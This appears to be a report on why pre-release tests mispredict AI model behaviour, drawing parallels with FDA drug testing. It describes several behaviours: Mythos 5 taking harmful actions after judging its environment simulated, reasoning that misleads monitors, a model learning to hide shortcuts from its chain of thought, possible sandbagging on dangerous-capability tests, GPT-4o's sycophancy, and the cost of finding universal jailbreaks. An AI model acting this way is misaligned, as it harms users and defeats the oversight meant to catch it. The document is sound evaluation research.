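| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits, immediately before the next step | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three steps earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record of a long-established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice from the system that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

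The first row is the most informative about evaluation awareness. Signs that the system was real raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 described it as real or possibly real from about 11% to 88%, but the model's behaviour hardly changed. A researcher who measured only those statements would have expected a large change in behaviour.

When Anthropic added a blunter line saying that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It seems to have needed certainty before it would stop, whereas a cautious person would have stopped on reasonable suspicion.

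For Opus 4.7, permission mattered much more than realism. This makes sense because the model was already treating the company as real but misjudged whether it had authorisation. A test for evaluation awareness alone would have missed that mistake.

The reminder of the task's limits had less effect on Mythos 5 the further back it was in the transcript. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started. Each rerun began with a long record of earlier actions, some of them already harmful, so the percentages do not indicate how often a model would behave this way from a fresh start.

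### Testing the same failure in a simulation

Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict this behaviour. None of its cybersecurity exercises had given the model both mixed signs about whether the setting was real and a task it could not complete within the rules. The company has since built such a test, in which an AI auditor simulates a realistic internet.

Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. They were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude they were in a simulation, and less likely to do serious harm when they reached that conclusion.

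In every harmful run, the model had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. In about three-quarters of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people or organisations it encountered as bots or actors.

This time, the models were right that the environment was simulated. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that does harm only in obvious simulations from one that would also decide the real internet was simulated and do harm there. Anthropic acknowledges that the simulated people's messages, which an AI wrote, may have sounded AI-written. The auditor also tries to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are a poor guide to behaviour in ordinary use. The fall from 82% to about a third is probably a real improvement, given that the newer models also did better in most of the replayed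 incidents, but it would be unwise to use 33% as a forecast.

### Making tests harder to recognise

An evaluator can remove the obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style wording. Just as pharmaceutical scientists check a dissolution test against blood levels, the evaluator can check the result by giving a model both test and real transcripts and asking which are tests. If the model labels 99% of the test transcripts and 5% of the real ones as tests, it can still tell them apart, and the evaluator has not hidden the test.

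By this standard, replaying real conversations works well. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Those conversations came from GPT-5.2's own deployment, so the comparison didn't test whether a new model would find its predecessor's replies suspicious. Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations. They forecast that it would say it was in a test 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, and the observed figure was 2.2.

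Agents are harder to test this way. An unreleased model can't safely repeat a task on live systems, because it might do the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second AI model imitate the tools' responses. At first, when a judge based on GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated continuation side by side, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitating model more information, including the original record of the task and a copy of the code as it was at the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. A more capable model might still detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

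Replay also can't show how a model behaves in situations that users rarely create. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and found nothing as severe as the four incidents it already knew about. To study rare situations, evaluators have to construct them, which makes it easier for the model to recognise that it is being tested.

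Another remedy is to make a model behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is in a test. Then *m* equals *n* in the formula and the bias disappears. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its constitution for Claude, a statement of how the model should act. Consistency is not enough, though. Mythos 5's behaviour barely changed when the evidence that its situation was real became stronger, but only because it was reckless in both conditions.

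Training can reduce the recklessness. Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. Some of these tasks are impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only for accepting that. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. But this evaluation also used simulated scenarios, so the models may have recognised it as a test.

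### Reading the model's reasoning

If a model writes in its chain of thought that it thinks it is in a test, an evaluator can at least discount the result. The chain of thought also helps catch other problems. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a monitor that reads it can detect reward hacking far better than one that sees only actions and outputs.

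Anthropic's incidents show that a model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's repeated statements about a simulation led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. In the research model's transcript, by contrast, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. The monitor flagged nothing when it saw the actions alone. A developer would therefore do better to run monitors both with and without access to the reasoning than to run only one kind.

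A model may also stop writing down what an evaluator needs to know. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which a small training run penalised a model for taking shortcuts. Features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts rose by 26%, but terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, which might have looked like success. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

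If those features track the number of shortcuts, by the end the model was taking about four times as many shortcuts without mentioning them. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer act on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning them, although the run was small and did not produce a model that Google released.

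The same thing could happen with evaluation awareness. A developer who penalised a model for writing "this may be a test" might remove the sentence without changing the model's ability to recognise a test. Even without a penalty, a fall in such statements is hard to interpret. They fell from 10.3 per 100,000 real replies for GPT-5.2 to 2.2 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have considered the possibility of a test less often, or it may only have written about it less.

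### Whether awareness matters for capability scores

Some evaluators may reply that this matters little for capability benchmarks, because a model that recognises a mathematics problem as a test has no obvious reason to get it wrong. Students, similarly, don't usually do worse because they know they are taking an exam. The figures for GPT-5.2 fit this view. When asked, it could identify almost every capability test, but during these tests it never mentioned being in an alignment test, and it rarely reasoned about grading in the mathematics and private question sets.

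The reply is weaker for programming benchmarks. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how its work would be checked in 29% of SWE-bench samples and 17% of MonorepoBench samples. A model that does this might try to pass the automated tests instead of doing what a user would want. Its score would then be too high, even though it was trying as hard as it could. This may be one reason the maintainers in METR's study rejected about half of the AI-written patches that had passed the automated tests, although METR studied other models and did not measure this effect.

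The assumption that a model performs as well as it can on a test is weakest for tests of dangerous abilities, because a low score makes it easier to release the model. A model that had come to favour its own release, or that recognised a dangerous request and held back, might do worse than it could. This possibility weakens SecureBio's argument that low scores are particularly useful. Google treats evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance as a separate topic in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

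Because scores on different capability benchmarks usually rise and fall together, an evaluator could look for a model that does well in most of biology but unexpectedly badly on questions about dangerous viruses. Such a gap would justify a closer look, but it would not prove that the model was underperforming on purpose, because removing this material from the training data would produce the same pattern.

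## People who search for failures

Most people who use an AI model want ordinary help and run into its failures by accident. A few look for failures because they want something the model should refuse, such as help breaking into a computer network. They may try to find a jailbreak, an input that gets past the model's safeguards, which include its training to refuse and the separate programs that check its inputs and outputs. A developer may accurately forecast how often ordinary conversations go wrong, for instance by deployment simulation, and still know little about what a determined attacker could achieve.

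### Average and worst cases

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 harmful requests, each worded differently, and the model refuses all but one. The 0.1% failure rate is a reasonable forecast for people who pick their wording at random from the same set. But an attacker who finds the wording that worked can use it again, and if it works reliably, the model will fail nearly every time for that attacker.

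An average-case test measures the failure rate over a fixed set of inputs, while a worst-case test looks for the input with the highest failure rate among all those an attacker could use. Testers can't try every input, so the highest rate they find is only a lower limit on the true maximum.

OpenAI reports a worst-case score for one of its jailbreak tests of GPT-5.6. When the simulated attacker has a large budget, a good score requires the model to withstand every attack and the AI grader to judge every attack correctly, so these scores vary more than an average would.

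Patel and colleagues propose ranking agents on reworded tasks, which would be a milder check. These tasks would show how agents handle different phrasings of a request, but would be less informative about attackers, who keep only the version that causes a failure.

### Trying again

If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

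1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

When *p* is 0.001, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. The chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000, and 95% after 3,000.

Attackers can do better than this if they learn from their failures. Suppose an attacker learns enough from the first 500 attempts to raise the chance of success on each later attempt from 0.001 to 0.005. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts then rises from 63% to 95%.

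Correlated failures have the opposite effect. Suppose one attacker in ten has an approach that works once in 100 tries, and the other nine have approaches that never work. The average success rate is still 0.001, but a randomly chosen attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of succeeding. That chance can rise if attackers talk to each other, because the one with the working approach can share it.

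Similar arithmetic can favour the defender when an attack takes many steps. OpenAI assumes that serious help with hacking would take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model. If an attack had 100 steps, all of which had to succeed, and each had a 90% chance with no retries, it would work about once in 38,000 attempts. This is why OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests without being redesigned and may raise the chance of getting past the safeguards at each step to nearly 100%.

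### Failures too rare to sample

Even when nobody is attacking a model, deployment can expose failures that testing missed, because it involves many more conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably be missing from a sample of 1 million, but a developer should expect about ten such failures in 100 million conversations. If the sample contains no failures, a standard rule of thumb puts the true rate at probably below 3 per million, which would still allow up to about 300 failures in 100 million conversations.

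Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the skewed sample. In an invented example, a failure occurs in one in 10 million conversations, and only in those about a particular kind of software, which make up 0.1% of the total. The failure rate within that group is one in 10,000, so a million conversations from the group should contain about 100 failures. Multiplying the group's rate by 0.1% gives the overall rate of one in 10 million.

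But researchers have to know where to look. Williams and colleagues point out that if a new model's abilities create a new kind of failure, conversations with the old model may never trigger it, no matter how cleverly researchers sample them.

### Forecasting from the worst few

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that had not yet appeared in a test. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A single answer shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time, so researchers estimate the probability by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular answer. They can then distinguish a query that produces the behaviour once in 100 tries from one that produces it once in a million.

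The highest elicitation probability tends to rise as the number of queries grows, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually effective one. Jones and colleagues found that this rise often follows a regular pattern:

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *A* × *n*^(−*c*)

Here *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. The researchers use it as their forecast for the most effective of *n* queries. They estimate the constants *A* and *c* from the ten highest probabilities in the test, then calculate *Q* for a larger *n*.

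In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. From the first to the second, −ln *Q* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. The formula implies that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | −ln *Q* | Forecast for the most effective query |
|---|---|---|
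| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would have found none with more than a 1% chance of causing a failure, but should expect a set of 100,000 to include one that is much more likely to cause a failure.

To test the method, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how effective the most effective of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were.

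The average error across all sizes was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by factors in the thousands. These errors are less serious than they sound because most of the probabilities were tiny. A forecast of one in a billion when the truth is one in a million is off by a factor of a thousand, but the query would hardly ever work in either case. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. This is an important advantage because underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

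Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of *n* queries succeeds when someone tries each once. The calculation is the same as for repeated tries, except that each query has its own *p*. The chance can be high even when no single query is likely to work.

Most of these experiments used the probability of one particular harmful sentence as a stand-in for all harmful answers. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time, and 75% of their predictions were correct. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as avoiding shutdown, with an average error of five percentage points.

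The forecasts depend on the assumptions that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the model will receive after release, and that attackers keep drawing from that distribution instead of refining the queries that nearly worked. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may well adapt in this way, in which case the forecasts would probably be too low.

The method also extrapolates beyond the data. Jones and colleagues tested it on sets up to about 1,000 times as large as the original sample, and they think it could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked whether the pattern holds that far.

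### How long safeguards withstand experts

Developers learn about attackers who adapt by hiring people to act like them. These testers change their approach after each failure and try to find a universal jailbreak. The result is usually how long they took, which is more informative than a pass or fail because they nearly always succeed eventually.

The British government's AI Security Institute reported on two years of this work in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. It found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. An expert took 10 minutes to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the same safeguards on another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

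That progress is real but uneven. Biological misuse is among the best-defended areas, and the testers usually found it much easier to get other kinds of harmful help. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In a public competition, scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, so a buyer could not use that benchmark to choose a secure model. The AI Security Institute thinks security depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

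Results from 2026 are similar. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

OpenAI made its largest effort so far for GPT-5.6, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks. Four private firms also tested the safeguards over more than a month. The best jailbreak from the automated search initially let a simulated attacker complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks, but none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

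The AI Security Institute nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The 0% result is therefore good evidence that OpenAI fixed one weakness, but we can infer little from it about how many others remain. More generally, defences that did well on fixed tests have done much worse against attackers who adapt.

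Unlike criminals, the institute's testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and see immediately how its classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider with the same skill would probably need longer, but there may be many outsiders, and they don't have to finish before a release date.

The non-profit research group FAR.AI measures security in dollars instead of hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a toolkit that automatically combines known kinds of attack. FAR.AI ran it against four models and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as hacking or biological weapons.

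| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

GPT-5.6 Sol withstood this toolkit but not the government's experts. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the tests took place at different times and with different access. But anyone who relied on the leaderboard alone would overestimate the model's security. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* itself warns that its figures are based on a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

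A single jailbreak can matter more to a government than any average score. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted it three days later because of a hacking-related jailbreak. The model returned on 1 July, after Anthropic dealt with the problem, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

OpenAI reports further progress with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability. The company says Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on an in-house set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 30 tries to have a 93% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, compared with five for Sol. Both models have other safeguards, so real attacks should be harder than that.

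OpenAI retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and also runs new attacks with its own automated attackers, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Retesting can show whether an update has reopened an old weakness. Only new attacks can reveal an unknown one, but OpenAI's automated attackers may miss what an outside expert would find.

### Opioid tablets and tampering

Drug makers also face people who search for failures. An extended-release opioid tablet contains enough painkiller for many hours, and someone who gets it all at once may get high or die of an overdose. The usual dissolution test is designed to represent a patient who swallows the tablet whole, so it does not show what happens when someone tampers with the tablet first.

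Some companies therefore design tablets to make tampering harder or less rewarding. The FDA calls these products "abuse-deterrent", and in 2015 it issued guidance on how to evaluate them. It asks for several kinds of evidence:

- In laboratory tests, the company tries to defeat its own tablet with a range of methods that people might use, and compares the results with those for an existing product.
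- In studies of blood levels, volunteers take the drug from intact and altered tablets. Researchers compare the peak concentration and how soon it occurs.
- In studies of abuse potential, people who have used opioids recreationally but are not dependent on them take the product under supervision and rate how much they like its effects.
- After the product goes on sale, the company monitors whether abuse, overdoses and deaths actually fall.

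Studies done before a product is sold can support a label statement that it should deter a particular kind of abuse, but only monitoring after sale can show whether it does. The FDA does not expect any of these products to be abuse-proof, because a tablet still has to deliver its opioid to the patient. AI developers have the same difficulty, since knowledge that helps someone defend a computer network can also help someone attack it.

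Opana ER, an extended-release tablet of the opioid oxymorphone made by Endo, shows why the monitoring is necessary. In December 2011 the FDA approved a new formulation that Endo had designed to resist tampering for snorting or injection. But the FDA was not convinced that the design would meaningfully reduce abuse, and in 2013 it refused to let Endo label the tablet abuse-deterrent.

Data gathered after the tablet was reformulated showed that people who abused Opana ER had shifted from snorting it to injecting it. Injection is more dangerous, partly because people share needles. The FDA linked injection of the reformulated tablet to an outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C, and to cases of a serious blood disorder. In March 2017 its outside advisers voted 18 to 8 that the product's benefits no longer outweighed its risks. In June the FDA asked Endo to stop selling it, the first time the agency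 had sought to remove an opioid from the market because of the consequences of abuse. Endo agreed in July.

People responded to the new tablet by changing how they abused it, so a study that counted only snorting would have recorded an improvement. A wrong laboratory result doesn't fully explain the problem, since the FDA had already doubted the evidence.

People can also switch products. Purdue reformulated another opioid tablet, OxyContin, in 2010. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) found in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* that heroin deaths then rose most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Similarly, if one AI model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can try another, which, on FAR.AI's figures, may be more than 100 times cheaper to break.

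### Cost, speed and the number of possible inputs

A fixed test of a tablet or an AI model can set limits only on attacks its designers already know about. Attacks on AI models are probably harder to anticipate than attacks on tablets.

Trying to jailbreak a model is much cheaper than tampering with a tablet. Each attempt may cost less than a cent, and an attacker can automate thousands of them, whereas someone who tampers with a tablet uses it up, has to buy another, and may be injured or killed by the result. The main risk to the attacker may be losing an account. Developers can ban people who keep trying, which limits *k* in the formula for repeated tries, although a determined attacker may open more accounts.

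There are also far more possible inputs to a language model than ways to alter a tablet. A chemist can sort those alterations into a fairly short list, because a tablet has only a few ingredients and chemistry limits how they can be changed. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible inputs of just 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but no tester could check more than a tiny fraction of the rest.

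Jailbreaks also spread faster than methods for tampering with tablets. A jailbreak is usually text, so a person who finds one can send it to thousands of others in seconds, and they can use it without understanding why it works. Tampering methods can be shared online too, but each user still needs the tablets and some practical skill.

Developers can respond just as quickly, which is a large advantage. A company that runs a model on its own computers can see attacks in its records and change the safeguards for every user within hours or days. A drug company may learn about a new form of abuse only from surveys, poison centres or hospitals, and it can't alter tablets that are already in people's homes. Opana ER stayed on sale for more than five years after the FDA approved its new formulation, whereas Fable 5 was back in use 19 days after the government restricted it.

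That advantage disappears for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute notes that users can cheaply remove these models' refusal training and switch off any separate monitors, and that the developer can't repair the copies. Building a model with the same abilities as the best commercial ones also becomes cheaper over time, so even strong safeguards on those commercial models may only delay misuse. The institute still considers the delay valuable because it gives defenders time to fix vulnerable software and prepare for attacks.

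## Conditions that change after release

A forecast can also go wrong when nobody is attacking the model, because the conditions it assumed may not last. After a developer releases a model, four things can change:

- Who uses the model, and for what. People who began by asking a chatbot about code may start asking it about their marriages.
- The model's tools and instructions. The developer may connect it to email, or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation.
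- The model itself. Developers often train a model further and keep its name.
- How people behave as they get used to the model. A user who has found it reliable may stop checking its answers, so the same mistake does more harm.

Most of these changes have counterparts for tablets. Doctors prescribe a drug to new kinds of patient, people take it with drinks that nobody tested, and the maker moves production to another factory.

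### The same model with a different failure rate

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system is tested on and the inputs it later receives. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 conversations about code and 10 of every 10,000 about personal problems. If 10% of its conversations are personal and the rest are about code, the overall rate is 1.9 per 10,000. If the personal share grows to 40%, the rate rises to 4.6, even though the model hasn't changed.

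A developer who knew the new shares could correct the forecast by reweighting the two rates. This doesn't work for a kind of conversation absent from the tests, because the developer has no failure rate for it.

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, which Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call performative prediction. For example, a developer might forecast 20 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies, add a filter because of the forecast, and then observe 10. The forecast would look too high by a factor of two, but it may have been right about the rate without the filter.

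The effect can persist if the developer bases each new forecast on the last result. Suppose there would be 20 cases without safeguards, and the developer adds enough safeguards to prevent half a case for every case in the forecast:

observed rate = 20 − 0.5 × forecast

A forecast of 20 leads to a rate of 10. A forecast of 10 leads to fewer safeguards and a rate of 15, and a forecast of 15 leads to a rate of 12.5. The numbers settle at about 13.3, the only forecast that matches the rate it leads to. If the safeguards prevented more than one case for every case in the forecast, the numbers would swing further apart each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated retraining settles down if the predictions affect the world weakly enough.

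Dissolution tests largely avoid this problem because predicting the blood levels a tablet will produce doesn't change conditions in the patient's gut. An AI developer can reduce the problem by stating which safeguards a forecast assumes.

### How much changing use matters

It is natural to assume that forecasts fail mainly because people use a new model differently from the old one. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays old conversations with a new model, allows a partial check. Williams and colleagues split the error in their GPT-5.4 forecasts into two parts:

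forecast ÷ real rate = conversation error × environment error

The researchers measured the environment error by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations and dividing the resulting rate by its real rate. Because the conversations were its own, any gap came from differences between the simulation and the live service. They measured the conversation error by dividing GPT-5.4's rate on GPT-5.2's conversations by its rate on its own. The two errors can partly cancel. If the environment makes a forecast three times too low and the older conversations make it 1.5 times too high, the forecast ends up two times too low.

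The environment mattered more for the worst forecasts. If it had matched the live service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, rather than the factor of 21 for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser for arithmetic. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the live service, a difference they have since corrected.

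That mismatch existed from the day of release, but it suggests that rates of misbehaviour can be very sensitive to a model's surroundings. If so, a developer who later changed the tools or the system prompt might shift those rates just as much.

The researchers also followed the real rates from week to week. The median variation within a single model release was greater than the median change between one release and the next. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between releases were greater. The weekly variation can't all be due to users, because OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods. Some of it is probably chance. If the analysis used the study's main sample of about 200,000 GPT-5.1 conversations over four weeks, a behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would have appeared only two or three times a week.

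Taken at face value, the variation is a reason to replay the most recent conversations available. Williams and colleagues instead used conversations from a longer period to cover more kinds of use and avoid seasonal quirks. Their GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January 2026, about six weeks before they began measuring GPT-5.4's real replies.

Replaying much older conversations gives another estimate of how much changes in use matter. WildChat is a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, when researchers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average factor error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Outside researchers normally can't show a grader the models' chain of thought. Hiding it raised the average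 error for dishonest and similar behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, although that difference could be due to chance.

WildChat also had different participants, so the gap between 1.75 and 2.44 isn't due only to time. Still, forecasts from conversations that were one to three years old and held with much weaker models were only moderately worse. For ordinary chat over a few months, changing use seems to cause some error, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause of the largest errors.

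Williams and colleagues say that their results are not evidence that the forecasts would remain accurate after a jump in a model's abilities or tools. All the forecasts concerned versions of GPT-5 that people used in ChatGPT for broadly similar purposes. If a new model can work alone for a day, people will give it jobs they never gave its predecessor, and those jobs won't appear in the old conversations.

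Simulated tools have a related weakness. An AI model simulating a tool can copy responses from the record of the original task, but that record is less useful if the new model approaches the task differently. The copied responses include failures such as lost connections, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

### A friendlier GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that hundreds of millions of people were already using. It started withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

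The update had been through several checks:

| Check | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None of the tests for release tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not block the release | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | It relied on ratings, preferences and usage patterns |
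| Conversations with expert testers | Some said the model felt slightly off | Sycophancy was not explicitly on their list |

OpenAI had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' unease. It chose the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies, and the trial measured the model partly by the same kind of rating. If the model had learned to please people in ways that were bad for them, this would have looked like success. A trial that measured something else, such as whether users later regretted following the advice, would have been more likely to expose the fault.

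OpenAI also weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It had separately tested changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem.

The way people used ChatGPT had also changed. OpenAI said people had begun to rely on it for deeply personal advice, which had been less common even a year earlier. Flattery could do far more harm in a conversation about stopping a medicine than in one about a spreadsheet. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, says the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

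OpenAI reacted quickly after releasing the update. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a great many were exposed to the update within a few days.

OpenAI has since concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". It has added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that it would let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

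### How drug regulators grade a change

The FDA has defined small changes to tablets in detail. *SUPAC-MR* (1997), its guidance on changes to extended-release and similar products after approval, sorts these changes into three levels by their likely effect on quality and performance.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely effect | Probably undetectable | Could be significant | Likely to be significant |
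| New manufacturing site | Within the same facility | On the same campus or an adjacent block | On a different campus |
| Change in the ingredients that control release | Up to 5% of their total amount | Up to 10% | Over 10%, or adding or removing one |
| Evidence about release | The usual dissolution test | Dissolution curves in three more liquids | A human study, or an established correlation |
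| Telling the FDA | In the annual report | In a separate submission, sometimes with approval first | Approval first |

The limits on ingredient changes are tight. The main tablet in AbbVie's correlation study of upadacitinib, an arthritis drug, was 20% polymer. If the polymer is the only ingredient that controls release, a Level 1 change could take it to between 19% and 21%, and a Level 2 change to between 18% and 22%. The study's other versions, with 10%, 15% and 35% polymer, would all be Level 3 changes. For drugs with a narrow margin between effective and harmful doses, even a Level 2 change in release-controlling ingredients requires a human study or a correlation.

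Two of the rules would be useful for AI. The first requires a company to measure each change in ingredients from the originally approved recipe, not from the last version. Without that rule, a company could raise the polymer content by 4% five times, call each step minor, and end up with 22% more than the FDA approved. An AI developer that compares each update only with the previous one could also miss a large change that builds up over several small ones. GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year.

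Under the other rule, a company that wants to make several changes together, or within a short time, should consult the FDA instead of grading them separately. The GPT-4o update illustrates the reason for this rule, since each of its changes had looked harmless when OpenAI tested it alone.

The grading system depends on knowing which ingredients control release, and AI developers have no comparable knowledge of training. Nobody can say that a new reward signal is 5% of whatever controls a model's honesty, so developers can't set a safe limit on the size of such a change and have to measure the resulting behaviour.

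Grading also covers only the changes that a company knows about. In Qiu's example of a polymer whose properties changed, the company noticed the change only because it had a sensitive dissolution method. Companies therefore keep collecting evidence after a change. They store samples from the first production batches, test them over time and send the results to the FDA each year. Patients' complaints, which first drew attention to Budeprion XL, are another source of evidence.

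In March, the FDA used *Recommendations on Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes Guidances for Industry* (2026) to ask companies which parts of the guidance still work. It is considering an update because methods of assessing risk have improved since the 1990s, although it still supports grading changes by risk. It reopened the comment period in June (FDA, 2026).

### Palladone and alcohol

Conditions can also change while the tablet or capsule stays the same. In January 2005, Purdue Pharma began selling Palladone, a once-a-day capsule of the strong opioid hydromorphone, in the United States. Someone who swallowed it with a strong alcoholic drink could absorb much of the day's dose at once, an effect called dose dumping.

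*The Effect of Ethanol on the Release of Opioids* (Walden, Nicholls and colleagues, 2007) describes how the company discovered the effect of alcohol on its capsules. In laboratory tests, the capsules released the drug faster as the alcohol content of imitation stomach fluid rose. That result prompted a study in volunteers. Each volunteer swallowed a 12 mg capsule straight after 240 ml of an alcoholic drink, and on another occasion without alcohol. They also took a medicine to block the opioid's effects.

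| Alcohol in the drink | Average Cmax ratio | Highest individual Cmax ratio | Average AUC ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.06 | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.89 | 5.72 | 0.96 |
| 40% | 5.53 | 15.8 | 1.26 |

The ratios compare each result with the same capsule taken without alcohol. After the strongest drink, the average peak concentration was more than five times as high, and one person's was almost 16 times as high. Total exposure (AUC) rose by only about a quarter, so a study that measured only AUC would have missed most of the danger.

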